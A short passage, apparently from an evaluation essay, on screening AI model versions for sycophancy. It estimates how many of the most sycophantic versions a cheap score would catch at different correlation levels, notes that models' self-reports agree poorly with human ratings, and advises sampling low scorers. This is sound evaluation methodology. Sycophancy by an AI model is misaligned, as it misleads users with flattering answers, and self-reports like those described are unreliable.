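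The score is useful for selecting versions for the long test only if it correlates strongly enough with behavior. If both follow bell curves and their correlation is .5, the top-scoring half of the versions will contain about 78% of the most sycophantic fifth, and the top-scoring fifth will contain only 44%. With a correlation of .09, the average that Contreras found between models' self-reports and human ratings, the top-scoring half would contain 55%, hardly more than a random half.

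A moderately valid score could therefore let developers skip half of the long tests, but they would miss about a fifth of the most sycophantic versions. The score is useful for deciding which versions to test first, but a low score isn't enough to declare a version safe. Developers should also run the long test on a random sample of the low-scoring versions to estimate how many sycophantic ones the screen has missed.
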